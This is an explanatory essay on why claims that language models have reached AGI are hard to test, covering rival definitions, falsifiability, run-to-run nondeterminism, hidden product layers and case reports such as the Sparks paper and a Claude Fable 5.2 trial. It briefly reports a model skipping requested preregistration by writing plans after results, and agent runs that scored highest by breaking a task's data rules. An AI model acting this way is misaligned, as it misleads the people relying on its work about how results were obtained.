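# Why claims that language models have reached artificial general intelligence are hard to test

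## What an AGI claim says and what a scientific test requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system with the breadth of ability of a human being, unlike a program that can only play chess. Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the term to a small community who still wanted to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when the rest of the field thought the idea disreputable. Business leaders later adopted the term, and it picked up other meanings along the way, including superhuman ability and even consciousness. The current dispute is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In September 2026, two of the most senior people in the industry said that one of these models had reached AGI, or practically had.

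### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable available at the time. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said of the arrival of AGI that "it might be about this model" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

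He did not say which definition of AGI he was using. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him at the same briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". AGI used to be a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Brockman pointed out that it no longer is, so an informal announcement now commits the company to very little. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman was even less precise in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

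Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more blunt, writing on social media a few days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, adds that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had made much the same announcement in March 2026, according to Business Standard. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he then cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Astra can have brought AGI only if the March announcement was premature. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can tell whether it was, so Huang doesn't have to withdraw either announcement.

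Both men's commercial interest is a reason to want good evidence, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. But it is hard to work out what that evidence would need to show. A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both statements and found no particular definition, test or threshold in either. Business Standard observed that OpenAI did not make a formal AGI claim in its launch materials.

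### Two definitions that call for different tests

OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term.

To test a system against the charter, someone would have to list the work that people do for pay, set the system and competent workers the same tasks, leave the system unsupervised, and count how often it did better. Each step needs a decision that the charter leaves open. "Most" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wages paid. Physical work may or may not count, and that choice alone could decide whether a system that can't do it passes. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026),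 Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, a shift in wages could change whether a system counts as AGI even if the system stayed the same.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule), defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea comes from a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, who treated intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it got, and how much the new tasks differed from familiar ones. A test based on this idea gives a person and a system a task new to both and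 compares how much practice each needs.

The two definitions are rivals. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls the economic definition a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", on the grounds that a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at any given task. That complaint seems fair if the question is about intelligence. But someone who wants to know whether a system can take over the work of an accounts department may not care how it acquired the skill, and has good reason to prefer the charter's definition.

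A single system could easily meet one definition and fail the other. A model trained on the records of every existing profession might outperform people at most paid work without supervision, yet need ten thousand worked examples to learn a new kind of job that a new employee picks up in a week. It would meet the charter's definition but fail ARC Prize's. A system that learns anything at a person's pace but starts with only a school-leaver's knowledge would meet ARC Prize's definition on its first day. It would fail the charter's, because it would outperform hardly anyone at hardly any job. Even after years of training, it might only match the people around it, and the charter's definition requires outperforming them.

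The definitions also differ in how much a single failure matters. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. ARC Prize's definition covers *any* skill, so one skill that children pick up and Astra could not learn would refute the claim. Under the charter, the same failure would matter little, because "most" allows exceptions and the charter counts only economically valuable work, which a task trivial for an eight-year-old may not be.

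ARC Prize's wording also doesn't specify when to start counting a system's practice. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. If training data counts as practice, today's language models look very inefficient compared with a child, but they can look quick if the count starts when they first meet the task. To address this, ARC Prize builds its puzzles only from concepts that people have at birth or acquire very early, so that extra reading gives less of an advantage. This makes the comparison fairer, but the puzzles cover only a small part of "any skill".

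Neither definition settles whether Astra is AGI. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI had given no Astra result on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks, which leaves open whether Astra meets the charter's standard. ARC Prize tested Astra and was impressed, but wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". There are also other definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. By his standard, AGI came years before the 2026 announcements. Other researchers have proposed graded levels or lists of criteria.

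### What would make the claim testable

Even if Brockman and Huang had each picked a definition, a scientist would still want an operational version of it, one that specifies what to do and what to count. For example, "moves the pointer past 20 kilograms on this scale" is an operational version of "heavy". In the Stratechery interview, Brockman praises the mathematician Alan Turing for this approach. In 1950, Turing set aside the question of what machine intelligence is and asked whether a person could tell a machine's conversation from a human's. Later in the interview, Brockman calls AGI "this blurry thing" and offers no operational version of it.

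An operational definition adds precision, but the thing it counts may be a poor proxy for the thing that matters. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Johnson's complaint about the Astra announcements is mostly about construct validity: a high score establishes strong performance on that benchmark, but claiming a new category of intelligence requires a separate argument.

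A testable claim also has to rule something out. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific statement and called it falsifiability. "Astra will outperform qualified bookkeepers on at least 60 of these 100 tasks" rules out a score of 59. Brockman's claim that the threshold falls at the last model, this one or the next rules out very little, because if Astra fails at something, the next model may still reach the threshold. A pollster could check his prediction about "most people's AGI threshold", but the poll would measure people's opinions of Astra rather than its abilities.

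Sceptics' claims must be testable too. Musser recalls that with each advance, such as the programs that beat people at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. A critic who does this every time is also making a claim that no result could disprove. Walsh's remark about the eight-year-old is closer to being testable than anything Brockman or Huang said, although he would need to name the tasks beforehand. Johnson says she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports withholding judgment rather than concluding either way.

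The claim must also specify which system it is about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem in mathematics. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and that Astra formalized and verified it, so Astra should not be credited with finding it. A claim that combines the achievements of several systems describes a system that nobody has built.

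Finally, other people must be able to carry out the procedure. They need the tasks, the exact instructions, the number of attempts allowed, the marking scheme and access to the system itself. Access is the hardest of these to get with a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own computers and outsiders can only send queries to.

### Three ways of repeating a study

Scientists repeat work in several ways, and the terms for them vary between fields. Here is one consistent set of terms, applied to an imaginary study in which a team asks a model 500 tax questions and finds that it answers 80% correctly, give or take 2 percentage points.

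- Repeatability: the same team, using the same system and procedure, gets the same result within the stated error. The team asks the same 500 questions again the next morning, and the model scores 79%.
- Reproducibility: another team, using the original system, materials and procedure, gets the same result within the stated error. A university abroad obtains the questions and the marking scheme, queries the same model in the same way, and gets 81%.
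- Replication: a new study, with fresh data or a fresh design, tests the same claim again. A third group writes 500 new tax questions to see whether the model really is that good at tax.

Repeatability, reproducibility and replication guard against different mistakes. A result that the original team cannot repeat may have been luck. If the team can repeat it but outsiders cannot reproduce it, the result may depend on a detail of the procedure that the team never wrote down. A result can pass both checks and still fail replication, for instance because the original 500 questions were in the model's training data and the model had in effect seen the answers. An AGI claim depends most on replication because it is about general ability, which no fixed list of questions can fully capture.

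### The model and the product

Repeating a study requires knowing which system it tested, but with language models, the same product name can refer to at least two things.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed unless the developer trains the model further. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next: P(next token | text so far, weights). After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". Other software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

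People almost always use a language model through a product such as ChatGPT, in which the company has added several layers around the model. A system prompt places the provider's instructions before the user's text, often without showing them to the user. Settings control options such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers. A harness, the software around the model, controls what input the model receives, what information is kept and which tools it can use. The product may also have a memory of earlier conversations and filters that block some requests.

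These layers change what the system can do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra's scores come from the company's research environment or its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompts and tools differ. With production safeguards off, Astra built working exploits for software flaws. The version that customers received at launch refused such requests. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

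Brockman and Huang seem to have meant the whole system rather than the model alone. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was "first and foremost a model release", but he also said that model and product "blur together". He considers it a detail whether memory is stored in the weights or in notes that the system writes to itself, as long as the whole behaves as one would expect of "a real AI". Both definitions also suggest the whole system. The charter's definition refers to autonomous systems that do work, and a model alone cannot open a spreadsheet. ARC Prize's definition requires the acquisition of skills. Since the weights stay fixed during use, anything Astra learns on a task must be in the text it is processing or in something that the harness stores for it.

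If the claim is about the whole system, the name "Astra" is not enough to identify it, because the same weights in a different harness are a different candidate for AGI. The harness also keeps changing. At launch, OpenAI's coding product Codex had an experimental option that gave Astra a new way to keep notes during long jobs, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. Someone who tested Astra in Codex on launch day and someone who tested it there a month later could therefore have tested different systems, even with identical weights.

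## Why a conversation with a language model cannot be repeated exactly

Two people who test Astra on the same day, in the same product, with the same opening message will probably still get different replies. Some of the difference comes from deliberate randomness and some from small variations in the model's arithmetic. More comes from parts of the product that neither tester can see, and from the testers, whose later messages depend on the replies they read.

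### Randomness in choosing the next word

Software uses a rule to pick each token from the model's probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that developers rarely use it today. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which more probable tokens are chosen more often.

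A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives every candidate token a raw score, y, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula, in which T is the temperature and N the number of tokens to choose from:

P(token i) = e^(y_i / T) / (e^(y_1 / T) + e^(y_2 / T) + … + e^(y_N / T))

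Suppose that only three words could follow "The weather tomorrow will be", with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| cloudy | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| strange | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the software picks the highest-scoring word more often, and a high temperature narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding instead, which always picks the highest-scoring word, here "sunny".

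At T = 1, two runs pick the same word with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 51%. Most words in a real reply are much more predictable than this one. But a reply may have hundreds of words, and one different word changes the text from which the model computes the rest.

In principle, a tester can make the draws repeatable by reusing the same seed, the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers. But *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that runs every test several times, reports that most providers either offer no control over the seed or don't keep results stable when their infrastructure changes. Testers often can't control the temperature either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set it. *ProactBench* (2026) found that some reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working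 before they answer, accept only a temperature of 1.

The randomness affects some models more than others. *When Elo Lies* (2026) gave several models the same programming-contest problems three times and scored the models with Elo, the rating system used for chess players. One model, MiniMax-M2, averaged 1832 on its first run, then 1503 and 1483 on the next two. Another, Kimi K2, had scores within about 30 points of each other.

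### Different replies at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, so the same weights and the same text should produce the same reply, but often they don't. In 2023, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* found that ChatGPT's code was more consistent at temperature zero than at the default of 1, but still varied. Researchers were still debating the cause at the time.

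The numerical part of the explanation is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The same thing happens when a computer runs a language model, but in binary and in far longer sums.

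According to *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the order can change from one run to the next because of how parallel work is scheduled on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models. A GPU's many cores may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that this popular explanation misses the main cause. When the company's engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical, bit for bit.

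One explanation is that a reply can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch because that is efficient. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The server would return exactly the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't see how busy it is, so the variation looks random to them.

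To test this, Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run its weights). The engineers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

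The engineers changed one thing and the variation disappeared, which is good evidence about its cause. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much the variation matters, because it used only one prompt and one model. The first difference between the responses was also trivial, since Queens is part of New York City.

The fix makes the model slower. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the slowdown to about 34%, and its version also works with random sampling. So a provider could offer repeatable replies if it accepted the slower speed.

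Rounding errors are tiny, so they change a reply only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. To measure the effect on scores, they ran a small reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three problems. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the arithmetic reduced the spread to zero but doubled the memory and time the model needed. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the spread was only about 1 point even with 16-bit numbers, so the 9-point spread is partly due to the small number of problems in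 AIME'24.

Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware on purpose, whereas Atil and colleagues tried to keep everything the same. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy in the best and worst runs still differed by as much as 15 percentage points. Models also look less stable when replies are compared by exact wording instead of by answer. On one set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of the questions, but used exactly the same words for only 36.8%. When the researchers ran one of the open-weight models on their own GPUs, without the usual speed optimizations, the variation disappeared, as one would expect if batching caused it.

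Small differences between runs have more time to grow in longer tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied agents that fix software bugs. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Within each set-up, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one set-up at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst run and 25.2% on its best. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

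Bjarnason and colleagues found no reduction in the spread at temperature zero. That seems to contradict *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, which recommends temperature zero because it greatly reduces variation. Both may well be right about their own tasks, because a long bug fix contains far more near-ties than a one-line answer about grammar.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ability that a tester wants to measure. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models in the bug-fixing study, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its developers' recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at zero. A tester who chose zero to make the results repeatable would have underestimated how well the model performs at its recommended setting.

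### Parts of the product that nobody outside can see

Everything described so far could happen with a bare model. Michaelov and colleagues argue that outsiders can't reliably attribute the behaviour they see in a product such as ChatGPT to the model inside it.

Few providers of chat products publish any part of the system prompt, though Anthropic does for Claude. This makes a conversation hard to repeat because language models are very sensitive to small changes in their instructions. Providers also don't generally say how their products pick tokens, so a tester can't assume ordinary temperature sampling. Filters may alter or block a reply after the model has written it. The product may also contain more than one model, with separate software choosing which one answers. If that software sends a question to a fast model today and a slower, more careful one tomorrow, the user may see only that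 the answer improved.

Even careful researchers can't record all of these conditions. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents on models that other companies hosted. They fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but the hosts chose which build of a model answered, and the researchers had no record of it. They point out that builds, load and routing can change at any time. The models had open weights, so the problem comes from hosting as well as from secrecy about weights.

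A chatbot's memory can also make a conversation hard to repeat. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, observes that many products carry summaries from one chat into the next, so the transcript of one chat may leave out part of the model's input. For example, a researcher might spend Monday explaining a new type of puzzle to a chatbot that keeps getting it wrong. On Tuesday she opens a new chat, and the chatbot solves the puzzle at once. She publishes Tuesday's transcript. When a colleague sends the same messages from his own account, the chatbot fails because his account contains no notes from Monday.

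In Tuesday's transcript, the system appears to need no practice, but it had already had an afternoon of it. Missing this would be a serious error under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which depends on how efficiently a system learns. Nor can the researcher ignore the memory as a nuisance if the AGI claim is about the whole product, as Brockman's seems to be, because Monday's conversation then changed the system she tested on Tuesday. A fresh account would remove her own history from the test, but not the hidden prompt, the filters or the routing.

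Unlike sampling noise, these hidden conditions can push every result in the same direction. A hidden instruction to keep answers short, for example, would apply to the tester's thousandth run as well as her first.

### The person on the other side

Benchmarks use fixed questions, but in a conversation the next question depends on the last answer. If two people ask a model where Feynman was born, the one who reads "Queens" might then ask what the neighbourhood was like, while the one who reads "New York City" might ask which school he went to. By the third message they are testing the model on different things, even though both first replies were correct and meant nearly the same.

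Even a small chance of divergence at each turn (one message and its reply) can make two long conversations unlikely to stay alike. Suppose that two conversations that have stayed materially alike so far have a 0.95 probability of staying alike through the next turn. The probability that they are still alike after n turns is then 0.95^n, which falls below one half at the fourteenth turn, to about 0.36 after 20 turns, and to about 0.08 after 50.

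The 0.95 is made up for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With 0.99 per turn, two conversations would still be alike after 50 turns about 61% of the time. The calculation also assumes that conversations never come back together after they separate, which is too pessimistic for some subjects. For example, two people who ask for help with the same proof may take different routes to the same argument. But an open-ended conversation about whether a machine understands something has no fixed end point for both conversations to reach.

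Software agents show a similar pattern without a human partner, because the programs they operate respond to their actions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks in business software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications and the least on simple tasks in one. It attributes this to the number of decision points, since an early difference can grow at each one.

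If a second experimenter sends the first experimenter's messages word for word, the messages soon stop fitting the model's replies. The twelfth message, for example, may thank the model for a suggestion it didn't make this time. It works better to give the model the original transcript up to some point and generate only the next reply, perhaps a hundred times. If 90 of the 100 replies contain the same insight as the original, the original was typical of what the model does at that point in the conversation. But the experimenter still doesn't know how often a conversation would reach that point.

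### Repeating a distribution instead of an output

A good objection is that scientists can confirm results without exact repetition. Physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and psychologists can't test the same person twice in exactly the same state, yet both fields produce results that others can reproduce. They do this by repeating the distribution of outcomes, meaning how often each one occurs. For example, different laboratories measure the same half-life for a radioactive isotope, even though the atoms in each sample decay in a different order.

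The objection is correct about randomness. An experiment can be repeatable and reproducible without producing the same words twice, because both standards allow for a stated error. Several studies have found that language models' scores change little from run to run. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The test cases were not always the same, but the success rate was close to 96% each time. In *ProactBench*, overall scores moved by less than 1.6 percentage points over three runs. On *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark of chip-design code scored out of 100, two of Anthropic's models had standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.5 points, again over only three runs. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests the use of particle physics software, ran its tasks five times on ten models under fixed conditions and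 found an average standard deviation of about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. It warns that this figure may not hold for models accessed through a provider's service.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that researchers should study the distribution of a model's outputs, and that forcing it to give one fixed output hides what it can do. The bug-fixing study supports this. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. Someone who saw the model solve a bug once would know that it could, but not whether it would do so consistently or only occasionally.

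Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times on one data-analysis task. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings, so comparing one run of each would have revealed little about which was best. The seven highest scores among the 312 runs all came from runs that broke the task's rules about data, so publishing only the best run would have meant publishing one that broke them.

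Repetition has limits even when randomness is the only difficulty. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculates that repeated runs on one set of 99 programming problems could narrow the margin of error by at most 23%, because much of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

The comparison with physics fails when the system changes or nobody has recorded the conditions. Suppose a chatbot solves 80% of a set of problems under Monday's system prompt and 60% under Tuesday's, and a tester who doesn't know about the change makes 1,000 runs on each day. The average is 70%, with a small margin of error, but it describes neither version. More runs would shrink the margin without making the average more useful. If she compares the two days she may notice the drop, but she can't tell what caused it or restore Monday's conditions. A physicist, by contrast, can record which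 isotope she used, and another laboratory can obtain the same one.

Psychology is a closer comparison, since people do change between tests for reasons that nobody records. But psychologists can recruit new participants from much the same population, whereas the owner of a closed product can change it for every user at once. Speed encountered this problem in *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) when she applied a standard method from psychology. She gave GPT-3.5 cognitive and personality tests repeatedly over about six weeks, typing each item into the chat window, because a person's scores should stay roughly stable over that period. The model's scores varied a good deal. She could give it the personality tests only by asking it to pretend that it was not an AI, and when she tried to repeat one of them on 28 July, the model began to refuse. She stopped at item 190 and never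 completed the comparison.

The variation that Speed did observe is hard to interpret because it may have come from random sampling, from changes to the product during those weeks, or from a real lack of anything like a stable personality. Nobody can separate these causes using her records, or go back now and make better ones. The problem gets worse over longer periods, as companies update and withdraw models.

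Some scientific uses of a closed model don't require repeatable output. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models good enough for existence proofs and for producing solutions that can be checked independently. A valid mathematical proof stays valid even if the model never finds it again. For measuring how well a model performs, they consider closed models adequate "only in principle", because a tester would need guaranteed access to a fixed version, and they know of no provider that offers this. With an open-weight model, a researcher with enough computing power can store the weights, record the software and settings, and control nearly everything on the model's side of the conversation.

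Mossel goes further, arguing from the same facts that claims about reasoning in language models fail Popper's test altogether, partly because even the original team, with a complete transcript, may be unable to repeat its own experiment. This seems too strong for a claim about success rates measured over many runs of a stored model, since another team could make the same runs and get a different rate. But it seems right about a claim of general intelligence based on one long conversation with a closed product. If a second experimenter tries to have that conversation and the model does badly, she can't find out whether the cause was chance, a change in the product or something she typed differently, so her result can't refute the claim.

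## Demonstrations, transcripts and claimed discoveries

Much of the public evidence for AGI comes from case reports, in which someone describes what a model did in one session or a few. Like a doctor's report of one patient's unexpected reaction to a drug, these can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. A further difficulty with language models is that nobody can run the same session again. But some sessions produce something, such as a mathematical proof, that other people can check without repeating the conversation.

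### Microsoft's "Sparks" paper

The best-known case report on AGI is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and twelve colleagues at Microsoft posted in March 2023. After using an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, they argued that one could reasonably view it as an early, still incomplete AGI. They took their working definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience.

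"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" mostly avoided standard benchmarks, because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in its training data. The researchers made up unusual requests, read the answers and asked follow-up questions, much as a psychologist might interview a subject. They asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three with the laptop on top. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. To check whether it had just memorized the code, they altered the drawing's code, removed the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. This was a good follow-up because GPT-4 had to tell which shape was the head, and memorized code would not help with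 that.

The authors called their approach "somewhat subjective and informal" and acknowledged that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. They chose the requests, judged the answers and decided which to publish. Readers can see that GPT-4's answer put the eggs in three rows, but they can't tell whether it would solve nine such puzzles out of ten or only two.

Outsiders couldn't find out either, because they didn't have the versions of GPT-4 that the researchers had tested. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so its researchers could use the model while OpenAI was still developing it. The public version had further safety training, and they warned that its answers might differ. The early model also changed during their tests. They asked it to draw a unicorn three times over about a month, and the drawing improved as OpenAI refined the model. A sceptic who got a poor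 drawing from the public version therefore learned nothing about the versions in the paper.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected within days that nobody could seriously test the claim in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" without access to GPT-4's training data. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that large companies were using the format of a research paper for public relations. Neither objection shows that GPT-4 lacked the abilities the paper described. I think the paper was right that GPT-4 was a big advance on earlier models, but the public could confirm that only by using the released version.

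### A trial of Claude Fable 5.2

In 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, published a more careful case report in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, about using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. His verdict was "almost", or "Jagged AGI", meaning expert ability with gaps.

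One task was to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects for equipment sales reps, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to fill the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

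For a research task, Fable studied what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick had asked it to preregister the study, or publicly fix the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. But Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results were in. The paper is 182 pages long, and Mollick says no human, himself included, has fully checked it.

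Mollick's account is more useful than most because he gives his definition, quotes several of his prompts and reports what went wrong. Anyone can also try the same requests on the released model, though it may differ from the version he had. But his first request was for "the most impressive thing I can share with people when you launch", which is a sensible way to look for the upper limit of a model's ability but doesn't measure its usual performance well. No human experts did the same tasks for comparison. The two tasks closest to an expert's job, the business and the research paper, both ended before anyone knew whether the work was good enough.

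### What a session report leaves out

Mollick at least describes where he stepped in. For a website about a poetry course, he rejected a joyless first version and then a childish second one. Mossel complains that people who announce AI discoveries generally don't publish the transcript, so readers can't tell how much of the idea was in the prompts. A researcher who writes "have you tried treating this as a problem about graphs?" may have supplied the hardest step. Even a full transcript can mislead if the product carried over notes from earlier chats. If the model is later updated, even the original team may be unable to repeat the attempt.

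Unreported failures are a separate problem. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each give a model one unsolved problem, and the model has a 1% chance of solving each. About ten succeed and publish. The rest have nothing to announce, so readers see only the successes. Mossel adds that claims of faster research need a comparison with what the same people could have done without the AI, given the same time and money.

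The model may also have retrieved the result. Developers keep much of their training data private, and it may include a known proof in another language or notation. Mossel describes how a user can be misled even when the model makes no false claim. The model reports that a search found no earlier version, and the user announces that the result is new. Asking a model what was in its training data doesn't help much either. When Speed asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they had seen her insight puzzles before, their answers were unrelated to whether they solved the puzzles.

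Mossel points to two earlier AI systems whose discoveries looked less impressive after other experts examined them. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found new ways to multiply matrices, but later work showed that standard search methods could find some of them too. In 2023, GNoME was credited with 2.2 million new crystal structures, but a significant portion turned out to be unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

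As a remedy, he would require the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model itself and the complete transcript for any discovery attributed to an AI. IBM's Granite models come with the first three, but none of the major commercial developers publishes its training data, so the standard would exclude every discovery by their frontier models. That seems reasonable for the claim that a model reasoned its way to a result without help, but it is too strict for the claim that the result is correct, because people can sometimes check that directly.

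### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any complex number s with a real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, and the many results that mathematicians have proved by assuming the hypothesis are true.

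Alpöge posted a four-page note rather than an ordinary paper. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the outline in the note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the accompanying code was the only reason to take it seriously. The code was a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check.

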